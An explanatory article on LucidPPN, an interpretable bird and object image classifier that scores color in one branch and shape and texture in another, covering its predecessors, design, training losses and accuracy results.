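# LucidPPN: Separating Color from Shape and Texture in Prototype Explanations

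## Why prototype explanations leave color, shape and texture unclear

LucidPPN is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label such as the species of a bird. Like other classifiers of its kind, it explains each decision by matching pieces of the photograph with examples from its training images. Unlike them, it scores color in one branch of the network and shape and texture in another. Mateusz Pach, Koryna Lewandowska, Jacek Tabor, Bartosz Zieliński and Dawid Rymarczyk, all at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, posted a preprint in May 2024 and published the work as *LucidPPN* (2025) at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They wanted to remove an ambiguity in the explanations of earlier models.

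### How a prototypical-parts classifier works

An ordinary image classifier returns a label without explaining it. Some tools construct an explanation afterwards, for example by highlighting the pixels that mattered, but that explanation may not match what the network computed. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead introduced ProtoPNet, a network that makes the explanation part of the computation. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2019, and most later work in this line starts from ProtoPNet.

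ProtoPNet learns ten prototypical parts for each class. A prototypical part is a visual pattern, such as the head of a particular woodpecker, whose presence in a new image counts as evidence for that class.

To classify a photograph, ProtoPNet first runs it through a convolutional network, which turns 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map: a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes roughly one patch of the photograph. A prototypical part is a list of numbers of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between the prototypical part and each of the 49 cells, and converts every distance into a similarity:

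similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the fraction finite when d is zero. The similarity is large for a close match and near zero for a distant one. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities as the prototypical part's score, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the image. For each class, it then multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds up the products. It predicts the class with the largest total.

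After ProtoPNet has learned its prototypical parts, a projection step in training replaces each one with the nearest patch description from a training image of the same class. Users can therefore see the patch that the network compares an input image with.

In the conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues show how the score is calculated for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a head from the training images with a similarity of 6.499, which is multiplied by a weight of 1.180 to give 7.669 points for the species. The wing adds 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points, and a third prototypical part adds 4.310. The total is 32.736 points for the red-bellied woodpecker, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The user sees the matches in pictures, which show that this head looks like that head and this wing looks like that wing. Accuracy fell modestly, by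 at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same networks without prototypical parts.

The woodpecker comes from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), the dataset researchers in this field use for most of their experiments. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with the positions of body parts marked. Two species may differ mainly in belly color, so a classifier has to pick up small local details, and anyone checking its reasons has to know which detail it relied on.

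ProtoPNet uses ten prototypical parts for each of 200 species, and the resulting 2,000 are a lot to read. Zieliński listed this number among ProtoPNet's limitations in the talk *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Part*. His group in Kraków had already developed two methods to reduce it. ProtoPShare (2021) merges similar prototypical parts after training. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, which learns during training which classes should share which parts and needs only 202 on CUB. All of LucidPPN's authors except Pach had worked on ProtoPool.

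LucidPPN builds most directly on PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced in 2023. PIP-Net drops the separate list of numbers for each prototypical part and instead uses one layer of the feature map per part. The value in each cell, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the patch there shows the part, and the highest value in the layer becomes the part's presence score. To score each class, PIP-Net multiplies the presence scores by weights and adds up the results. The weights can't be negative, and training pushes more than 99% of them to zero. On CUB, a prediction rests on about four prototypical parts for the winning species. PIP-Net illustrates each part with the roughly ten training patches that match it best, whereas ProtoPNet shows only one.

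### What the similarity score leaves open

If the explanation is that this head looks like that head, the user does not know which feature made the model treat the two image patches as similar. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) named this problem prototype ambiguity in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*.

An image patch has a color, a shape and a texture. The network encodes all three in a single list of numbers and compares two patches by the distance between their lists, which is one number. The woodpecker's score of 6.499 might come from the red on its head, the line of the bill, the pattern of the feathers or some mixture of these, and the calculation doesn't separate them. The explanation is faithful, since ProtoPNet did compare those two patches and add 7.669 points, but it doesn't show why the patches matched.

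A user will probably assume a reason anyway, and it may be the wrong one. People rely on shape when they judge whether two things are alike, while Pach and colleagues write that neural networks are generally biased towards texture and color. The literature that Nauta and colleagues cite is more mixed. One well-known experiment found a strong texture bias in networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but other experiments found a bias towards shape or color. The argument holds even without a general bias towards texture and color, because networks differ in what they rely on and a user cannot tell from a patch what a particular network uses.

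Nauta and colleagues give two examples from a ProtoPNet they trained on CUB. In the first, a patch from a white pelican matches a patch from a test image. The match is unsurprising, but the prototypical part could stand for a white neck, an orange beak or the shape of the beak. By their analysis, the hue and shape of the beak mattered most. Guessing the wrong feature does little harm here, since all three suggest a pelican.

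In the second example, the prototypical part is a greenish patch from a Spotted Catbird, and ProtoPNet gives a high similarity to a patch of a different color from a bird of another species. A user who takes the prototypical part to mean "green" will find the match absurd. Both patches have a dotted pattern, and according to the analysis, texture, contrast and shape produced the match, while hue was unimportant. The same user would also wrongly expect the network to give a low similarity to any dotted bird that isn't green. Nauta and colleagues care about users' ability to predict the model, which they call simulatability, because it is much of what an interpretable classifier is for.

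### Showing more patches

If one patch is ambiguous, showing several might resolve the ambiguity. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, a method based on this idea. It represents each prototypical part as a ball with a learned radius in the network's internal space, rather than as a single point. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity score, so every training patch there illustrates the part equally well, and the user can look for what these patches have in common. Accuracy stays about the same.

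Showing several patches for each prototype can help. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet shows one patch with a red throat, and a user would naturally conclude that the red throat mattered. ProtoConcepts shows patches with both red and gray throats. They all share the gray head and the way it passes into the body, so the red throat may not be the only feature that mattered.

Pach and colleagues object that every additional patch still mixes the same features. A set of patches can rule out a feature only if the patches differ in it, as the hummingbirds' throats happened to. Ten patches of a male cardinal's head would all show red, a crest and much the same plumage, so the user still couldn't tell which feature mattered. This must be common, since many prototypical parts draw their patches largely from one species. Ma and colleagues concede part of this, acknowledging that the meaning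 of their visual explanations still depends on how the user interprets them.

PIP-Net's ten patches have the same weakness. Nauta and colleagues checked how often the ten best patches for a prototypical part contain the same body part, and found 93% on CUB test images, against 46% for ProtoPNet. Part of the gap comes from PIP-Net's newer underlying network; with the same type as ProtoPNet, it reached 65%. But the measure only covers which body part the patches show, so ten patches of a head score the same whether the network matched them on the head's outline or its color.

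### Altering the image

The other remedy is to test the network directly. Nauta and colleagues change one feature of an image, run both versions through ProtoPNet and measure how far the similarity score falls. They reduce contrast by blending the image with its average gray, and saturation by blending it with its own grayscale version. They shift the hue of every pixel to change color, and displace pixels along a sine wave to distort shape. They weaken texture with a denoising filter that smooths fine detail but keeps the outline. They tune all five alterations to change the network's internal description of an image by the same amount on average, so that the scores can be compared.

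For one image and one prototypical part, the local importance score is a subtraction:

local score = similarity to the original image − similarity to the altered image

Both terms refer to the same location in the image. If a blue bird turns purple and the similarity hardly changes, hue was unimportant for that match. A global score describes the prototypical part in general by averaging the local scores over all training images, weighted by each image's original similarity. Without the weights, the many images that don't contain the pattern would pull every global score towards zero.

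Nauta and colleagues applied this method to all 2,000 prototypical parts of a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy on CUB. Most scores were positive, as expected if weakening a feature usually weakens the match. Saturation and contrast had only a moderate influence. The influence of shape, texture and especially hue varied widely, so any of them could be decisive for one prototypical part and nearly irrelevant for another. Among several pelican patches that look almost the same to a person, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

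Some of the results contradict what a person would guess. One prototypical part shows a webbed foot, but hue mattered most and shape mattered little; the best-matching images from other species had red feet. Another seems to show a red eye, but hue scored rather low, and the best matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. These checks are the most convincing evidence in the paper, since there is no ground truth for what a network relies on. A statistical check is harder to believe, because Nauta and colleagues report that the global scores do not differ significantly between training and test images, but their p-values are tiny, which in an ordinary test of this kind would indicate a difference. They also acknowledge that the image alterations can overlap, because a filter that removes texture may also soften shapes.

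Pach and colleagues object that a statement such as "color is important" leaves unclear which color matters. Ma and colleagues had raised the same objection to explanations that call texture important without specifying what kind.

How much this matters depends on the patch. When the patch is plain yellow and the hue score is high, a user can infer that yellow matters. The pelican patch is harder to interpret because it contains both white and orange but has only one hue score. Shifting the hue also leaves pure white unchanged, so the test can detect reliance on the orange beak but not on the white neck. A prototypical part can also match different images for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues found one whose global score favored shape, while individual test images matched it because of hue, texture or contrast. A user who wants the reason for a particular decision therefore also needs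 the local scores, which require five altered copies of the image.

### Whether the problem persists

The available evidence suggests that newer models still have this problem. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net and compared them on four datasets with 22 measures. They could often guess what a prototypical part stood for from a single image. When they compared the test image with the nearest training image, the guess tended not to hold, and a prototypical part often turned out to encode several concepts at once. PIP-Net was the most interpretable of the three but still showed similar mismatches. Its prototypical parts also kept to one body part much less consistently across the whole test set than earlier figures for the ten best patches would suggest.

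Schlinge and colleagues' versions of the models were weaker than the originals. PIP-Net lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy on CUB. They attribute this mainly to a coarser feature map, with 7 by 7 cells instead of 28 by 28, and coarse cells may well blur concepts together. Most of their measures concern where a prototypical part responds and how stable it is, and none separates color from shape. However, they infer that ProtoPNet and ProtoPool mostly encode generic shape and color information instead of distinct body parts, based on how close together the internal descriptions lie. This indirectly supports the diagnosis behind LucidPPN.

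## How LucidPPN scores color apart from shape and texture

LucidPPN separates color from shape and texture before scoring an image, whereas methods that use extra patches or altered images try to explain a score that already mixes them. It makes two copies of each photograph. A grayscale copy goes to a branch called ShapeTexNet, and a tiny color copy, too coarse to show much shape or texture, goes to a branch called ColorNet. Both branches use the same list of prototypical parts. For each part, each branch produces a resemblance score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it finds that part, and the model multiplies the two scores.

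The paper's running example is a CUB photograph of a Lazuli Bunting, a North American songbird whose male has a blue head and an orange breast. Pach and colleagues first crop the photograph to the bird, as is usual with this dataset.

### The grayscale branch

ShapeTexNet's copy replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with a single gray value:

gray = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

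The weights approximate how bright each color looks to a person, so green has the largest weight and blue the smallest. Different colors can produce the same gray. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pure red of 255 and a pure green of 130 both become a gray of about 76, so ShapeTexNet cannot distinguish them.

The grayscale conversion preserves brightness, however, so a pale throat still looks lighter than a dark one. A network may also link a shape with the color that usually goes with it. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested this on other vision networks by training small classifiers to read colors from the networks' internal representations of grayscale images. When objects were given unusual colors before the conversion, the classifiers could barely recover those colors, but they could often identify the object's usual color. The experiment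 also evened out brightness, which LucidPPN does not do. ShapeTexNet therefore can't detect that a particular head is blue, but it may well respond to a kind of head that is usually blue.

The grayscale copy passes through ConvNeXt-tiny, a standard convolutional network, with its original classification layer removed. LucidPPN adopts a change that Nauta and colleagues made to this network for PIP-Net, reducing the stride of the last layers (the step by which a layer moves across the image) from 2 to 1. This refines the feature map from 7 by 7 cells to 26 by 26. Pach and colleagues give LucidPPN's grid as 28 by 28 in one place and 26 by 26 in another. With either size, a cell corresponds to a patch roughly eight pixels wide.

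Each cell holds 768 numbers, which one more layer converts into a single number per prototypical part. LucidPPN has K parts for each of M classes, so it produces K × M maps. With four parts for each of the 200 species in CUB, that makes 800 maps, one of which might stand for the head of a Lazuli Bunting. A sigmoid function then squeezes every number a in every map into the range from 0 to 1:

sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

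ShapeTexNet's resemblance score for a part is the highest value in that part's map, and it is the counterpart of PIP-Net's presence score. Each part in LucidPPN belongs to only one class, unlike in PIP-Net. Averaging the scores of a class's K parts gives a prediction, so ShapeTexNet can also classify images on its own, without color.

### The color branch

For ColorNet, the model shrinks the color photograph until it has as many pixels as ShapeTexNet's maps have cells, so each pixel of the small image covers the same area as one cell. Shrinking removes fine detail, so a patch of narrow black and white stripes can turn plain gray.

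ColorNet consists of six layers of 1×1 convolutions, which process each pixel separately instead of combining it with its neighbors as ordinary convolutions do. The layers expand the three color values to 20, 50, 150, 200 and 600 numbers, and finally to K × M scores, again with a sigmoid at the end. In the four-part CUB model, ColorNet therefore maps each color to 800 scores. It gives a certain blue the same score for "Lazuli Bunting, head" wherever that blue occurs, including in the sky.

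ColorNet needs more than one layer, but two work almost as well as six. A single layer can only divide the space of colors with one straight boundary and give higher scores to one side, so it cannot score a medium blue above both the lighter and darker blues around it. In Pach and colleagues' test on CUB, accuracy was 80.3% with a one-layer ColorNet, about what ShapeTexNet reaches alone, compared with 81.4% with two layers and 81.5% with six.

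### Combining the two scores

For one prototypical part, let s(i, j) be ShapeTexNet's score at the cell in row i and column j, and let c(i, j) be ColorNet's score at the same cell. The model multiplies them cell by cell and keeps the highest product as the part's aggregated resemblance score, r:

r = max over all cells of s(i, j) × c(i, j)

The score for a class is the plain average over its K parts:

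class score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

The model predicts the class with the highest score. This last step has no learned weights, so every part of a class counts equally, and a user doesn't have to look up the weight of each match.

For the Lazuli Bunting, Pach and colleagues show these scores:

| Prototypical part | Shape and texture | Color | Aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
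| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The average is 0.8575, which rounds to 0.86. The fourth part is the weakest match, and its shape and texture lower its score more than its color does.

Because the color score is never above 1, multiplying by it can only lower a part's score or leave it unchanged, so the right color can't make up for the wrong shape. Pach and colleagues considered a weighted average of the two branches and expected similar accuracy. They rejected it because the weights might differ between datasets, and users would have to account for them when reading an explanation.

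The order of operations also matters. Suppose the part is a blue head and an image has only two locations. The first shows a head of another color, with a shape score of 0.9 and a color score of 0.1. The second shows blue sky, with a shape score of 0.2 and a color score of 1.0. LucidPPN multiplies the two scores at each location, which gives 0.09 and 0.20, and then takes the maximum, so the part scores 0.20. If it took each branch's maximum first, it would combine the head's shape with the sky's color and score the part 0.9, even though the image contains no blue head.

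This works only if a cell corresponds to the same place in the image in both branches. Pach and colleagues assume that it does, because convolutional networks broadly preserve the layout of an image. The match is only approximate, because ColorNet's score for a cell depends on one pixel of the shrunken image, while a cell deep in a network like ConvNeXt also takes in information from the surrounding area.

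The three scores shown to the user must also come from the same location, or the color score and the shape-and-texture score would not multiply to the combined score. Pach and colleagues read the color score where the prototypical part is most active, but they don't specify whether they mean in ShapeTexNet's map or in the combined one. The choice would matter in the invented example, where ShapeTexNet's map peaks at the head and the combined map peaks at the sky. For a good match like the bunting, both maps will usually peak in the same place.

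### Finding the parts without labels

LucidPPN uses part supervision to train each prototypical part to respond on a given part of the object, so that the first part of every species is a head and the second a wing. Outlining heads and wings by hand would be slow and expensive, so Pach and colleagues take the outlines from PDiscoNet, which van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues introduced in *PDiscoNet* (2023). This network learns to divide birds into parts from species labels alone.

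PDiscoNet also starts with a convolutional network that turns the photograph into a grid of descriptions. It learns K + 1 reference descriptions, one for each part and one for the background. At each cell, it measures the distance d_k between the cell's description and reference k, and calculates how far the cell belongs to part k:

share of part k = exp(−d_k²) / (sum of exp(−d²) over all K + 1 references)

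The shares at a cell add up to 1, so they divide the photograph into soft-edged regions. For each part, PDiscoNet averages the cell descriptions, weighted by that part's shares. Its classifier predicts the species from only the resulting K summaries, so training on species labels favors regions that help tell species apart.

This alone wouldn't guarantee regions that a person would recognize as parts. Van der Klis and colleagues add a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, for each of four further requirements:

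- A part should be compact, so the first loss penalizes regions that spread across the image.
- Parts should differ from one another, so the second penalizes similar summaries.
- A part should stay on the same piece of the bird when the image is shifted, rotated or rescaled.
- Every part should appear somewhere in each batch of training images.

LucidPPN also removes whole parts at random during training. Otherwise the model could rely entirely on the head, which is often the most informative part of a bird, and learn nothing from the other parts.

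PDiscoNet's regions agree only partly with human annotations. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the body parts marked in CUB, it scored 57 with sixteen parts and 38 with four. Without the loss that keeps parts distinct, the sixteen-part score fell to 36. The discovered parts also have no names until a person looks at the regions and labels them "head" or "wing", and in a four-part model these labels can be a rough fit.

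LucidPPN uses PDiscoNet's regions as masks and discards the species predictions. Pach and colleagues compute the masks once, before training, and note that any method of finding object parts could produce them. Once trained, LucidPPN classifies new images without PDiscoNet.

### The three losses

Training has to place the parts correctly, get as much as possible out of shape and texture, and make the final prediction accurate. LucidPPN has one loss for each aim:

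total loss = 1.4 × L_D + 1.0 × L_S + 1.0 × L_A

Pach and colleagues found the weights by trying different values. All three losses use binary cross-entropy, which compares a score p with a target t between 0 and 1:

BCE(p, t) = −t × log(p) − (1 − t) × log(1 − p)

If the target is 1, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The part alignment loss, L_D, compares ShapeTexNet's maps with PDiscoNet's masks. For a photograph of a Lazuli Bunting, it averages the binary cross-entropy between the bunting's K maps and their corresponding masks over all cells. Each map should be high inside its mask and low elsewhere. The loss leaves out the maps of all other species because their parts shouldn't respond strongly to this bird. ColorNet doesn't need a separate alignment loss because its scores are multiplied by ShapeTexNet's, and the product can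 only be high where ShapeTexNet's score is high.

Without L_D, accuracy drops markedly and the prototypical parts of a class all collapse onto the most distinctive one. Pach and colleagues show this collapse for the Blue Jay and the Yellow-headed Blackbird. Increasing the weight on L_D makes the maps overlap more with the masks, but beyond a certain point it lowers accuracy.

L_S, the shape-and-texture loss, trains ShapeTexNet to classify without color. It compares the grayscale branch's resemblance score for every part of every class with a target, which is 1 for parts of the correct species and 0 for all others. In the four-part CUB model, each photograph has 4 targets of 1 and 796 of 0. The loss applies to each part separately, so the bunting's wing has to score high even if its head is enough to identify the species. When a part isn't visible, the two losses conflict because L_S still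 has a target of 1 for that part's highest value, while the mask for L_D is nearly empty.

LucidPPN includes L_S because the network can otherwise rely on one branch and leave the other poorly trained. A color is much easier to learn than the shape of a bill, and Pach and colleagues cite research on networks with several kinds of input, where training each branch on its own task helps each branch learn more. They report that LucidPPN performs worse without L_S, but the figure they cite for this varies the weight of L_D instead, so the size of the effect is unclear.

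The classification loss, L_A, has the same form and targets as L_S but uses the aggregated scores. It is the only one of the three losses that involves ColorNet. Since multiplying by a color score can't raise a part's score, ColorNet reduces this loss mainly by giving low scores where ShapeTexNet has matched a plausible shape to the wrong species.

Both branches train together for 40 passes through the data, though the ConvNeXt backbone stays fixed for the first 15. Training uses the usual random image distortions, except those that change color. Pach and colleagues expected ShapeTexNet to need a head start because its input is more complex. But when they started ColorNet later, accuracy hardly changed and ColorNet became less selective. They measured this by color sparsity, the share of 125 evenly spaced colors that ColorNet scores below 0.5 for a part. A late start lowered that share, so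 more colors passed as a match.

### Why the scores don't compete

PIP-Net uses a softmax function where LucidPPN uses a sigmoid. Softmax makes the values of all parts at a cell add up to 1. Nauta and colleagues chose it to assign each patch to exactly one prototypical part, which keeps the parts distinct. The drawback is that each part's value also depends on the other parts' values. Suppose three parts all match a patch poorly, with raw values of −3, −6 and −6. Softmax gives the first part 0.91 because the other two match even worse, while a sigmoid gives it 0.05.

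LucidPPN's scores can therefore be read on their own. A score near 1 means that the part matched strongly, not just better than the others. The scores can also be used to check whether the patches shown to users illustrate a part, since such patches should score close to 1. In *SIDE*, Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025), including Tabor and Rymarczyk, make the same argument about the scores of whole classes. Their newer model replaces softmax with sigmoids so that several similar snake species can score high for one photograph.

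Pach and colleagues' second reason is that one patch may match the parts of several classes. For example, two related species can have nearly the same head, and sigmoids allow both heads to score high. However, the training targets work against this, because L_S and L_A both push the part scores of every species except the correct one towards 0.

### What the user sees

LucidPPN illustrates each prototypical part with five gray patches, a color bar and five color patches, whereas PIP-Net uses ten color patches. The gray patches come from the training images with the highest ShapeTexNet scores for the part, so they show what the model matched without color. The color patches come from the images with the highest aggregated scores.

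Pach and colleagues make the bar by sampling pixel colors from the ten best color patches and arranging them with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The bar lets users see which color mattered, which answers their objection to explanations that only identify color as important. But it does so indirectly, because it shows colors that occur in the best patches, and some of those colors may have played no role in the match. Since ColorNet's output depends only on three color values, one could also feed it a range of colors and show those that score high.

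For a single prediction, the display shows the photograph next to a schematic drawing of a bird, with pointers to where the parts matched. Each row shows the gray patches with their score, the color bar with its score, and the product of the two scores. The average of the products appears at the end, such as 0.86 for the bunting.

Part supervision makes it easy to compare two classes, because each numbered part covers the same region of the bird in every species. A user can compare the heads of two species, or their wings. PIP-Net doesn't support this, since its parts have no fixed order and their number varies from class to class. Pach and colleagues compare two very different birds, the Green Violetear, a hummingbird, and the Bay-breasted Warbler. The four parts of the winning species score 0.90, 0.63, 0.80 and 0.81. The lowest-scoring of these has 0.9 for shape and texture but only 0.7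 for color. No part of the other species scores above 0.02, with at most 0.2 for shape and texture and 0.1 for color.

The same layout can describe a class without referring to any photograph. In a two-part model trained on flowers, the displays for osteospermum and black-eyed Susan differ mostly in their color bars, while those for blackberry lily and wild pansy differ in their gray patches.

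## What the separation achieves, what it costs and what stays mixed

LucidPPN gives up some accuracy to score color separately from shape and texture. Pach and colleagues measured its accuracy on four datasets: the 200 bird species of CUB, 196 car models, 120 dog breeds and 102 kinds of flower.

### The price in accuracy

Comparing LucidPPN with PIP-Net doesn't isolate what is lost by separating color from shape and texture, because PIP-Net also lacks part supervision. Pach and colleagues therefore also trained a single-branch model with the same architecture and part supervision as ShapeTexNet, but with full-color photographs as input and no ColorNet.

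| Accuracy (%) | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 95.0 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| Single-branch model | 86.6 | 91.9 | 82.7 | 95.6 |

LucidPPN beats PIP-Net on cars and flowers and loses to it on birds and dogs. But the single-branch model beats both on all four datasets, so LucidPPN's two wins probably come from part supervision. The last row shows that separation lowers accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on birds, 3.3 on dogs and less than one on cars and flowers. Pach and colleagues call the loss small or negligible, which understates it on birds, where LucidPPN makes 38% more errors than the single-branch model.

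These results come from a LucidPPN with twelve parts per class, while the displays described above have two or four. Accuracy rises with the number of parts, so shortening the explanation lowers accuracy somewhat further. Accuracy also depends on the underlying network. With ResNet-50, an older network, LucidPPN reaches only 75.5% on birds, compared with PIP-Net's 82.0%. Part of that gap arises because PIP-Net's ResNet-50 had already been trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs.

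An ordinary classifier, a plain ConvNeXt-tiny like the one inside ShapeTexNet, does better still. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) report in *ProtoQuant* that it reaches 88.4% on birds, 92.4% on cars, 92.0% on dogs and 97.1% on flowers. On birds, the single-branch model comes within 2 points of that, so most of LucidPPN's gap seems to come from the separation. On dogs, the single-branch model is 9 points behind, so something else must explain most of the gap. This division is only rough because the training setups differ.

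Using prototypical parts alone no longer has to reduce accuracy much. ProtoQuant, which Zieliński and Rymarczyk co-wrote, keeps the ConvNeXt network fixed and learns a shared list of prototypical parts on top of it. It reaches 87.6% accuracy on birds and 91.2% on dogs. With ten parts per class, its accuracy on birds falls to 67.2%, but fine-tuning raises it to 86.1%. However, ProtoQuant does not separate color from shape and texture, so its explanations do not reduce prototype ambiguity.

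LucidPPN also needs a trained PDiscoNet before its own training can start. Of the nine prototype models that Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) compare in *OPAL*, including their own, only LucidPPN depends on an outside model. They count this as an extra layer of training and tuning. Pach and colleagues report that 71.2% of LucidPPN's prototypical parts keep landing on the same annotated body part across images, a measure called consistency, against 28.3% for ProtoPNet. Since PDiscoNet's masks train each part to stay in one region, the higher consistency is a benefit of part supervision and little evidence about the color branch.

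### What ColorNet adds

Pach and colleagues also compared the full model with ShapeTexNet alone. Adding ColorNet raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.8% on birds, from 78.6% to 78.9% on dogs and from 93.6% to 95.3% on flowers. On cars, accuracy stayed at 91.7%. They conclude that color matters for natural objects but is not critical for cars, because the same car model comes in many colors.

That is plausible for cars, but ColorNet's gain is a poor measure of how much color matters for a task. ShapeTexNet is trained to classify images without color, so ColorNet can only improve accuracy where the gray image isn't enough to identify the class. If the crest and bill already identify a cardinal, its red adds nothing to accuracy, even if red alone would have been useful. The gray image may also contain information about an object's usual color, as the experiments in *Canonical Color as a Lens into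 Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* suggest.

ColorNet also misses color patterns because it scores each pixel alone. It cannot detect, for example, that a yellow band lies above a red one. ShapeTexNet cannot detect this either if the two bands are equally bright. The single-branch model can use such patterns, but LucidPPN loses them by separating color from shape and texture.

A better estimate comes from comparing the single-branch model with ShapeTexNet, because they share an architecture and differ mainly in whether they receive color:

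| Percentage points | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-branch model's lead over ShapeTexNet | 6.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Part of it that ColorNet recovers | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

By this estimate, color contributes about four times as much on birds as ColorNet's gain suggests. ColorNet recovers most of the lead on flowers and almost none on dogs, possibly because a petal often has a single color, which one pixel can convey, whereas many dog breeds have coats with patches of several colors. The estimate is also uncertain, because the underlying network was first trained on color photographs and gray input may handicap ShapeTexNet for reasons other than the missing color.

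### Changing the colors

Altering the colors of test images shows more directly what the models rely on. Pach and colleagues rotated the hues in the CUB photographs by random amounts, then scaled the red, green and blue values of each pixel to restore its original brightness. A red bird might turn green but would look the same in a black-and-white photograph.

| Accuracy on CUB (%) | Original colors | Altered hues |
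|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9 | 53.0 |
| LucidPPN | 81.9 | 71.7 |
| ShapeTexNet alone | 80.3 | 80.3 |

ShapeTexNet's result follows from the design of the test. The alteration preserves brightness, the only information ShapeTexNet receives, so the network's input barely changes. The result confirms that the alteration worked as intended but adds no new information about the network.

PIP-Net lost 30.9 points and LucidPPN lost 10.2. In their caption, Pach and colleagues describe LucidPPN's drop as half of PIP-Net's, but by their figures it is about a third. The comparison omits the single-branch model, so one can't tell how much of LucidPPN's advantage comes from the separate branches and how much from its other differences from PIP-Net.

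The test also shows that ColorNet has more influence than its small gain in accuracy suggests. Adding it puts LucidPPN 1.6 points above ShapeTexNet with natural colors, but 8.6 points below with altered hues. Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on the use. In bird identification, color is useful evidence, so a cardinal that appears green should be harder to identify with confidence, and a model that ignored color entirely would lose that information.

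Pach and colleagues then recolored images of two classes and compared LucidPPN with the single-branch model. They turned the Lamborghini Aventador, which is typically red in the dataset, green and yellow. In 24 cases, LucidPPN still recognized the Aventador while the single-branch model classified it as a Gallardo, which is usually green, or a Diablo, which is usually yellow. In 3 cases, only the single-branch model was right. They also recolored the Cardinal yellow and indigo. LucidPPN alone was right 34 times, and the single-branch model alone was right once. In one example, the single-branch model classified an indigo cardinal as an Indigo Bunting.

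LucidPPN can classify these images correctly even though a wrong color lowers the correct class's score. Suppose the indigo cardinal's head scores 0.9 for shape and 0.2 for color as a cardinal, and 0.1 for shape and 1.0 for color as an Indigo Bunting. The products are 0.18 and 0.10, so cardinal still has the higher score.

Pach and colleagues hand-picked these two classes and give counts without saying how many images they altered. Still, the Lamborghini case is useful because LucidPPN and the single-branch model are almost equally accurate on cars, so accuracy alone would not reveal that one of them had learned to tell some car models apart by their paint. Anyone who wants to rule out such a shortcut has a good reason to use LucidPPN, which loses almost no accuracy on cars.

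### How well the patches illustrate the parts

The scores explain little if the patches shown with them are poor examples of the part. A good example should score close to 1, and in the CUB model, 61% of the patches that illustrate prototypical parts have an aggregated score above 0.9. These patches must also score above 0.9 in each branch, since neither branch can score above 1. The other 39% match their part less well and may lead a user to misunderstand it.

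Pach and colleagues tried two remedies. Pruning, which removes the parts whose patches score below 0.9, cuts accuracy from 81.6% to 79.3%. The alternative is an additional loss that penalizes a part if no image in a training batch gives it a score near 1. With this loss, up to 95% of the patches score above 0.9. Its effect on accuracy depends on its weight:

| Accuracy (%) by weight of the added loss | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
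|---|---|---|---|
| All parts kept | 81.6 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| Poorly illustrated parts removed | 79.3 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

At a weight of 0.05, pruning doesn't reduce accuracy. The 95% figure probably comes from a weight of 0.1, because Pach and colleagues mention a small drop in accuracy alongside it. Their printed formula for the loss doesn't match their description. It penalizes the lowest-scoring image in the batch, which would push every part to appear in every image. They presumably meant the highest-scoring image.

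### Shape, texture and brightness

LucidPPN does not separate shape from texture, because ShapeTexNet gives one score for both. Pach and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the method cannot extract texture, shape or contrast. It therefore does less than they promise in the abstract, where they say it will clarify "whether the model's decisions are based on color, shape, or texture".

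In Nauta and colleagues' study, a greenish patch of a Spotted Catbird matched a patch of another color, apparently because both were dotted. If LucidPPN made the same match, it would show a high score for shape and texture and a low one for color, so the user would no longer think that "green" was the reason. But the user still couldn't tell whether the dots or the outline had mattered.

Brightness also stays mixed, though less obviously, because both branches receive it. ShapeTexNet receives only brightness, and ColorNet receives red, green and blue values, which also contain it. A low color score can therefore mean that the hue is wrong or that the right hue is too dark, perhaps because the bird is in shade. Black, white and gray differ only in brightness, so the difference between a white throat and a black one can lower both of LucidPPN's scores, even though most people would call it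 a difference in color. Multiplying the two scores then counts that difference twice.

Pach and colleagues tested a version that could reduce this overlap, in which ColorNet receives only the hue of each pixel. Compared with full color, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 81.1% on birds and from 95.0% to 94.1% on flowers, and barely changed on cars and dogs. White and gray have no hue, and software usually gives them the same value as red, so this version may confuse white petals with red ones. That could explain the loss on flowers.

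### Evidence from outside the patch

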